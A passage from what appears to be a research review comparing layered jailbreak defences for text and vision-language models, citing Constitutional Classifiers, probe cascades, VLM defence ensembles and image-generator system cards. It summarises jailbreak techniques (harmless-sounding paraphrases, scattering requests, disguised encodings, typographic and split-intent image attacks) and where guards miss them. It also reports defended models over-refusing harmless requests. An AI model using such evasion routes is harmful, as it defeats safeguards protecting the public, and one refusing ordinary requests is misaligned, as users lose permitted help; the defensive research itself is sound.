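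Luo and Han left out multi-turn attacks, though they acknowledged that these pose substantial risks. Combining guards won't help if all of them miss a request that builds up over several messages.

Luo and Han also did not vary the protected model's training, so we can't tell from their results what the parameter layer adds. They left out the strongest commercial models because the attacks rarely worked on them in trial runs.

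### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard classifiers placed around a Claude model to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed the system for deployment and paid people to try to break it. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to generate harmful and harmless examples, which the developers translate, paraphrase and disguise with known jailbreaks before training the classifiers on them. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new training data.

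One classifier reads the input, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and stops it if the estimated risk passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code for the answer, since the output classifier could miss harmful content written in code.

The developers measured what each layer added, on a random tenth of the prompts that their human testers had written:

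| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that worked on the trained model, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of those. Both rates were measured only on attacks that had passed the earlier layers, so the gain from using the two classifiers together is real.

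The results show much less about safety training. The testers wrote their prompts against the whole system and often reworded the questions until they sounded harmless. Sharma and colleagues think this is why even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Such prompts contain little that would trigger a refusal. In another test, the developers used only attacks that had worked on a model without safety training. The safety-trained model failed 86% of the time, and the version with classifiers less than 5%. Neither test included a model with classifiers but no safety training, so it remains unclear whether safety training still helps once the classifiers are in place.

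### What the testers broke

Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. If each of ten independent steps has a 60% chance of a good answer, the chance of getting through all ten is about 0.6%. Real attackers can retry failed steps or look elsewhere, so this calculation overstates the protection, but it shows why a jailbreak had to produce a whole set of answers in the tests.

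Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They had to obtain answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, though nine contained more than six such answers. No report contained more than five answers in full detail.

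The most successful testers used harmless-sounding paraphrases or elicited very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the classifiers had worked. A programming error had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier flagged an answer.

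The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. That version did well on automated tests, but it did not go through the thousands of hours of human testing in which no one found a universal jailbreak for the prototype.

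### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a system that refuses few requests and has been tested by people. They found two weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a longer harmless text so that the input classifier did not recognise it, or get the model to answer in disguised language that a classifier could not understand without seeing the question. Such tricks also confuse the protected model. On a set of difficult science questions, one trick lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find other tricks that impair the model less.

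The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues then used a cheap classifier to read everything and a better one to read only what the first flags.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the hidden states of the protected model. These states already exist when the model writes its answer, so reading them costs almost nothing. Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token as it arrives. The opening of a dangerous answer may be perfectly harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position t by

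$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ at 1, a position scoring 3 gets about 20 times the weight of one scoring 0. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty, but pays heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

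$$z_{\mathrm{final}}=0.55\,z_{\mathrm{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\mathrm{classifier}}.$$

The second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe sends to it, so an attack that evades the probe evades both. In a stack where any layer can block, the attack would have to evade every layer. The benefit of the probe's screening role is that it can raise many false alarms, because an alarm only sends the exchange to the second classifier. In a month of traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

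On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, the probe combined with a separate classifier performed better than two separate classifiers combined. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers. This supports combining different mechanisms, but Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, and the attacks were not designed to defeat the new combination.

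OpenAI divides the work similarly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its 2025 systems first run a fast classifier that checks whether the topic is biology, and run a more compute-intensive one only if it is. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. Akinrele and Gowda add that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5, called a system card, describes protections for user inputs, tool use and final answers. The earlier card for GPT-4 already described a combination of safety training and monitoring, and in it OpenAI acknowledged that the model's protections remained brittle against some attacks.

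### How much stronger the successor is

The next table compares four versions of Anthropic's system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost relative to the first | Refusals in real traffic |
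|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. The gain in security is less certain, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed during the testing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest discovery in any other version. But the fastest discovery tends to come sooner when there are more discoveries,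 so this measure favours the system with the fewest.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, which is the fairer comparison. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. All these rates are low partly because the classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon. A system that also had to judge fraud, self-harm and hacking would meet many more borderline requests. Within the covered fields, false alarms affect legitimate scientists. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

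Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The two-stage version had passed the same kind of test, in which no attack got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the reward programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

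## Whether the combination holds against image-based attacks

The evidence so far on combined layers comes almost entirely from text. Chen and colleagues make a wider claim, about both text-only and multimodal models. In their abstract, they describe "consolidating shared mechanisms and proposing unified defense principles", but they don't explain there what makes the principles unified.

### Three meanings of "unified"

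The same categories of defence exist for text and for images, but this is only the weakest sense in which the combination holds against image-based attacks. *SHIELD* (2025) sorts the defences of vision-language models into input and output filters, safety prompts, safety training, and suppression of unsafe output, and each has a counterpart for text. However, a category can contain one method that works on text and another that fails on images, so shared categories don't show whether a model is protected.

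A stronger reading is that the same mechanism works on both text and images. JailGuard offers some support for this, since it did about equally well on text and image attacks in its developers' tests, though with different settings for each. *Omni-UBench* can check this for guard classifiers, because it tests the same guards on 22 kinds of attack drawn from both text and image test sets.

The strongest reading of the claim is that the same stack of defences holds against both text and image attacks. Developers of vision-language models need this because the attacker chooses whether to use text or images. Suppose a stack lets through 2% of text attacks and 40% of image attacks. On a test set with equal numbers of each, attacks succeed 21% of the time on average, but a sensible attacker will send images and succeed 40% of the time.

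### Two ways to change what a model refuses

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of combined defences for VLMs. It tests 28 defences and combinations on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. It leaves out guard classifiers and other external filters, so everything tested acts on the model or rewrites its input.

The single defences fall into four groups. System reminders add safety guidelines, a written policy or worked examples to the model's instructions. Model optimisation covers fine-tuning, DPO and SafeDecoding. In query rewriting, the model first describes the image, as in ECSO, or states the user's intention, then answers with that text as context. Noise injection masks part of the image, turns it upside down, or scrambles some words.

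To see how each defence works, Long and colleagues asked the model directly whether it would comply with a request or refuse it. They read off the probability of the "refuse" option, swapped the order of the options, asked again and took the average. For a set of requests D, the shift caused by a defence δ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\left[p_\delta(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\left[p(x)\right],$$

where p(x) is the probability of refusing request x without the defence and p_δ(x) is the probability with it. They calculated the shift separately for harmful and harmless requests, and also measured whether the two distributions of probabilities moved apart.

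Long and colleagues found that system reminders and model optimisation made models more cautious about all requests, an effect they call a safety shift. For example, if a model refused harmful requests with an average probability of 0.4 and harmless ones with 0.2, such a defence might raise these to 0.6 and 0.4. Query rewriting helped models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which they call harmfulness discrimination. In the same example, it might change the averages to 0.6 and 0.1. Noise injection had little of either effect, probably because the test images contained no fragile perturbation for the noise to break.

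Asking the model directly to judge a request is only a rough guide to whether it will refuse to fulfil it. Across defences, the results of this direct question had a rank correlation of 0.59 with how often the model refused when it had to answer. The model tended to refuse more readily when judging a request than when asked to fulfil it.

### What the combinations did

Long and colleagues then counted refusals in generated answers on two test sets. One consists of harmless requests and MM-SafetyBench images that combine a picture with harmful words. The other, MOSSBench, contains openly harmful image-text pairs and harmless ones that tend to look suspicious. The table shows results for the smaller model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

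| Defence | MM-SafetyBench, harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench, harmless refused | MOSSBench, harmful refused | MOSSBench, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Safety guidelines | 12% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
| Worked examples | 15% | 3% | 37% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 20% | 5% | 50% | 12% |
| SafeDecoding | 8% | 3% | 31% | 6% |
| Guidelines and worked examples | 18% | 5% | 40% | 6% |
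| Worked examples and fine-tuning | 60% | 10% | 65% | 23% |
| Worked examples and SafeDecoding | 38% | 4% | 55% | 13% |
| Image description and stated intention | 9% | 3% | 20% | 2% |
| Stated intention and guidelines | 36% | 3% | 51% | 14% |
| Image description and guidelines, image removed | 96% | 75% | 93% | 84% |

Worked examples made the model refuse 15% of the harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, fine-tuning made it refuse 20%, and the two together made it refuse 60%. Two separate filters with the individual rates could block at most 35%, even if they never blocked the same request. The combination can exceed that limit because both defences act on the same model. For example, if a request has a refusal score of 0.3 and the model refuses above 0.5, two defences that each add 0.15 will cause a refusal only when combined. This explanation is inferred from the figures, but it suggests that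 layers inside a model can reinforce each other in a way that separate filters can't.

Combining worked examples with fine-tuning also increased refusals of harmless requests. On MOSSBench, the refusal rate was 5% with worked examples alone, 12% with fine-tuning alone, and 23% with both. Pairing two reminders had a much smaller effect on refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

Long and colleagues conclude that combining defences with the same mechanism strengthens that mechanism, and that mixing the two mechanisms gives a better balance between safety and helpfulness. (Confusingly, they call the same-mechanism combinations "inter-mechanism" and the mixed ones "intra-mechanism".) The first conclusion fits the results for reminders combined with model optimisation, but support for the second is weak. On the 7B model, worked examples with SafeDecoding, both of which cause a safety shift,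 did about as well as the best mixed pair, which combines the stated intention with the guidelines. The 13B model refused 27% of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests and 49% of harmful MOSSBench requests with that mixed pair. With worked examples alone, it refused 25% and 52%, and slightly fewer harmless requests.

The strongest useful combination pairs worked examples with fine-tuning, which covers the perception and parameter layers. Long and colleagues never tested a separate input defence, retrained weights for the main model and steered decoding all together, and they had no output check.

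The defences added a modest delay to harmless requests. Worked examples with fine-tuning raised the average time from 3.6 to 4.6 seconds, and combinations that rewrote the query took around five seconds. With worked examples and fine-tuning, harmful requests took less time than before because refusals are shorter. General ability was almost unchanged, with an MM-Vet score of 28.4 against 29.1 for the undefended model, but that score does not reflect the rise in refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests from 3% to 23%.

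### The same defences against text and image attacks

Long and colleagues also ran their defences on a small version of JailBreakV-28K. Some of its attacks are text jailbreaks paired with an image, and others put the harmful content in the image itself. This is close to a test of one stack on both modalities, with the same model and settings. The table gives the share of attacks that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused.

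| Defence | Text templates | Text persuasion | FigStep | Words in image | Picture with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 62% | 9% | 12% | 5% |
| Image description | 38% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning | 70% | 85% | 9% | 59% | 23% |
| Worked examples and fine-tuning | 79% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 59% |
| Stated intention and fine-tuning | 60% | 77% | 95% | 71% | 27% |
| Image description and guidelines, image removed | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

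Combining worked examples with fine-tuning helped against both text and image attacks, but the model still complied with 86% of the FigStep images. A developer who looked only at the text results would have thought this combination fairly strong. Combining fine-tuning with a stated intention seemed to solve the FigStep problem, with the model refusing 95% of the images, but the 13B model refused none of them with the same combination.

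Asking for a description of the image appears to have made the 7B model much more vulnerable to persuasive text. Judging from the published rates, only about 13 requests used persuasion, and every group other than the templates had fewer than 25. The small differences in the table could easily be chance, but a fall from 62% to 8% probably isn't. One possible reason is that the extra step draws the model's attention to a harmless picture and away from the request.

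Long and colleagues also tested a text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B. They had to replace the image safety data with text safety data, and the picture description with a summary of the request. The same two mechanisms appeared in the refusal probabilities. This is reasonable evidence that the mechanisms work in both modalities, but not that a single set of defences would, because they rebuilt the defences for the text model. They found broadly the same pattern in three newer VLMs, again in refusal probabilities rather than generated answers.

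### Single defences on a stronger model

LLaVA-1.5 has weak safety training, so a defence that helps it may add little to a commercial model. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences and 13 multimodal attacks, and tested most of the defences on GPT-4o. A model scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and its fit to the request and level of detail from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were at least 3, which is stricter than checking that the model didn't refuse.

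The table shows attack success on GPT-4o for ten of the 13 input and output defences. FigStep is a typographic attack, and HIMRD is a split-intent attack. CS-DJ surrounds the harmful content with distracting pictures, and MML disguises the request so the model must decode it from the image and text together.

| Defence | Acts on | FigStep | HIMRD | CS-DJ | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 56.6% |
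| AdaShield | Input | 1.3% | 1.4% | 9.1% | 37.9% |
| JailGuard | Input | 9.1% | 10.1% | 3.1% | 56.1% |
| ECSO | Input, after a first answer | 8.3% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| CIDER | Input | 9.2% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 55.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Input | 8.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Input | 9.4% | 1.3% | 21.6% | 55.7% |
| QGuard | Input | 2.6% | 1.1% | 18.7% | 0.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | Output | 4.6% | 3.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
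| ShieldLM | Output | 9.1% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output | 8.5% | 7.6% | 18.4% | 19.9% |

No defence did well against all four attacks. AdaShield was the best against text in images but let through two thirds of the otherwise successful MML attacks. Llama Guard 4 stopped nine tenths of the otherwise successful split-intent attacks and almost none of the others. ShieldLM made no real difference to the success of MML attacks, although Jia and colleagues describe it as consistently keeping attack success low.

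Jia and colleagues never combined the added defences with each other, but GPT-4o's own safety training was active throughout, so these tests do combine two layers and give some information about whether the two layers miss the same attacks. GuardReasoner-VL had blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests shown as images in an earlier test, but it missed about 88% of the FigStep attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o. Some of those requests may have been fairly mild, since a harmfulness score of 3 was enough to count as a success, and a guard may reasonably let mild requests pass.

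The defences in the table have different weaknesses, so combining them looks attractive. JailGuard does well against CS-DJ, and QGuard does well against the other three attacks. If both only block requests and the prompts stay the same, the pair can let through no more of each attack than the better of the two does alone, so attack success would be at most 3.1% in every column. This figure is calculated from separate tests rather than measured, and an attacker could look for prompts that evade both. The pair might also block a lot of ordinary traffic. JailGuard flagged about a fifth of the harmless image inputs in its developers' own tests, and Jia and colleagues' comparison reports only attack success, not how often each defence blocks harmless requests.

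The comparison also covers two defences on LLaVA-1.5. Fine-tuning on VLGuard cut FigStep's success rate from 15.5% to zero and the split-intent attack's from 20.2% to 1.2%. CoCA, which steers decoding, cut those rates to zero and 0.3%, respectively. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests, CoCA made another model more vulnerable to FigStep, so its effect evidently depends on the model or the setup.

Low attack success on a weak model can simply mean that the model couldn't follow the attack. MML succeeded on only 0.7% of requests to undefended LLaVA-1.5 and 0.3% to DeepSeek-VL2, but on about half of those to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus. Ability wasn't the only factor, as MML succeeded on 15% of requests to GPT-5 and only 8% to Claude Sonnet 4. A defence that seems unnecessary on a small model may still matter on a larger one.

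This comparison of defences does not include perturbed images. Jia and colleagues tried five attacks with optimised images on MiniGPT-4 without any added defence, and the success rates ranged from 15% to 63%. Some of these attacks also optimised the text. Earlier results for decoding methods such as Immune and ETA suggest that optimised images remain harder to stop than typographic ones, but none of these studies tested optimised images against a full stack of defences.

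### Robustness or over-refusal

Some defences have cut the success rate of image attacks to almost zero with very little effort. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) collects published results in which fine-tuning on VLGuard cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from over 90% to zero, and AdaShield did nearly as well on other models. Guo, Jiao and colleagues found this suspicious and examined how the defended models responded to harmless input.

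Guo and colleagues then gave the defended models safe photographs and asked only for a description. The models often refused, and they also refused many questions that had been cleared of harmful content. Some of those questions no longer made sense without their original image, so Guo and colleagues rely on the increase in refusals rather than the absolute rate. They call the problem over-prudence and conclude that it explains much of the defences' apparent success.

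Long and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, after fine-tuning on VLGuard alone, refused every harmful request from MM-SafetyBench, along with 91% of the harmless ones. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary examples lowered these rates to 97% and 57%. They compare defences by averaging the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, so a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 50%.

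| Training or defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average, MM-SafetyBench | Average, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard | 55% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard with ordinary examples | 70% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning on SPA-VL with ordinary examples | 58% | 69% |
| The same SPA-VL fine-tuning, with worked examples | 75% | 71% |
| Image description and guidelines, image removed | 60% | 55% |

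By this measure, the model did no better on MOSSBench with VLGuard alone than with no defence. Combining worked examples with fine-tuning produced a real improvement on MM-SafetyBench. On MOSSBench, where the harmless requests look suspicious, the combination scored only two points higher than fine-tuning alone, so most of the additional safety came from refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless.

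The average weights both kinds of mistake equally, which won't suit every service. An operator who expects few attacks should give much more weight to the harmless requests, and might then prefer fine-tuning alone to the combination.

Part of the apparent robustness may come from the grading. Guo and colleagues added a short instruction telling models to say "I'm sorry" after answering. The models still answered, but a keyword grader counted the apology as a refusal, so measured attack success on FigStep fell almost to zero. On MM-Vet's harmless questions, InternVL2 apologised every time and lost only a little accuracy.

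Long and colleagues used a keyword-based grader, and in their safety guidelines they instructed the model to reply "I am sorry" to dangerous requests. That wording guarantees that the grader will detect a refusal, which could favour the guidelines over defences that refuse in other words. A keyword-based grader can also count refusals as successful attacks. Guo and colleagues used language models to screen requests, and when they added image captions, measured attack success with Qwen2.5 rose from 11% to 80% on one set. They found that the model was often refusing in words that weren't on the keyword list.

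Guo and colleagues also compared keyword grading with Llama Guard, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where p_o is how often the graders agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Most values were close to zero or negative. This is worrying, though kappa can be misleading when nearly every answer gets the same verdict. If two graders each call 95% of answers safe and agree on 90% of them, chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero despite the high agreement.

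### Safeguards on generated images

Some of the few published results from deployed multimodal systems come from image generators, where the request is often plain text and the harm is in the generated picture. The VLM attacks above typically use an image to help extract harmful text. The operator of an image generator can inspect its output directly, so success at blocking harmful pictures doesn't show that the same system would resist a harmful image as input.

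OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three defences that closely match the three layers. The chat model's safety training can lead it to refuse to start the image generator. Text and image classifiers can block the prompt. After generation, other classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's policies can block the image.

OpenAI measured the blocking layers with and without the chat model's refusals. The results show, for one image generator, how much safety training adds once classifiers are in place, which Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers had not established.

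| Test prompts | Unsafe output, blocking only | Unsafe output, with refusals | Harmless requests refused, blocking only | Harmless requests refused, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the prompts from human testers, trained refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results that the other layers missed, but more than doubled the number of permitted requests that were refused. On the prompts meant to resemble real use, they made hardly any difference to unsafe results or to refusals of permitted requests. A developer could reasonably leave out trained refusals for ordinary images and still use them for the most serious kinds of abuse.

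OpenAI trained one of the image classifiers to recognise photorealistic children in uploaded pictures, and deliberately accepted false alarms by tuning it to label doubtful cases as children. It caught 97% of the children in a test set, but about a fifth of the images it labelled as photorealistic children were something else. Since the system doesn't allow edits to realistic pictures of children, some adults won't be able to edit photographs of themselves. Most people would probably accept these false alarms here, but the same setting would be hard to defend for, say, violence in historical pictures.

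### Whether the image and prompt checks overlap

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the best available figures on how much multimodal defence layers overlap. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images and used the consensus of ten judgements by a model grader to identify the images that broke the rules. It then checked which of those images each layer would have caught. In "thinking mode", the generator reasons and can use tools before producing the image.

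| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected to be missed by both if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

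The last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's counts. The two checks' failures have a correlation of about 0.08 in standard mode and 0.02 in thinking mode, so they are close to independent. In Luo and Han's results for text, by contrast, one output guard missed nearly everything that another missed. A plausible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's prompt check examines the user's request and its image check examines the generated picture, which may be obviously forbidden even if the prompt sounds innocent.

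The comparison between modes also shows why gains from separate layers don't simply add up. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one, and it produced less than a third as many forbidden images per attempt. But the remaining forbidden images were harder to catch, and the combined checks missed 12.5% of them instead of 3.9%. Forbidden images that got through therefore made up almost the same share of all images in both modes, because the better-trained model had mostly removed cases that the later checks would have caught anyway.

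A model graded these results, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the image check, which would make the detection rates look too high. The card also gives no rate of wrongly refused requests, so readers can't tell how much the measures behind the low figures hinder ordinary users.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that two versions of Images 2.5 showed unsafe images for 1.1% and 1.4% of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.6% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. The 1.6% is nearly twice the rate in the earlier card for Images 2.0, presumably because the prompts or the scoring had changed.

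The layers' contributions varied greatly by subject. Blocking provided most of the protection against sexual content. In one version, it stopped 89% of the prompts, while only 10% led to a safe picture. For political content, the proportions were almost exactly reversed. An operator who removed a layer because it seemed redundant on average might therefore lose most of the protection in one category.

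Images 2.5 also has a check that analyses uploaded images and prompts together to detect malicious edits. Defending against split-intent attacks needs this kind of joint check, but OpenAI doesn't report a separate result for it.

Some dangerous images contain the same information as a harmful text answer. When testing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked for infographics that could help a novice make toxins, and an expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help. In response, OpenAI applied an image version of its biological safety policy to all inputs and outputs. It tested the monitor for this policy on 772 such images and says the monitor performed comparably to the text systems, but it did not publish the rates.

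### Attackers who know about the stack

Long and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and OpenAI all measured their defences with prepared prompts. OpenAI's outside testers of the GPT-4o image generator were free to use jailbreaks and change tactics, but the published rates come from replaying their conversations against the safety stack. A replay can't show what the testers would have tried after a refusal.

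*Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) targets VLMs protected by a combination of safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters, and reports a way to evade both kinds of filter together. So although OpenAI's two checks were nearly independent on prepared prompts, that result gives a developer little assurance against an attacker who searches for inputs that pass both.
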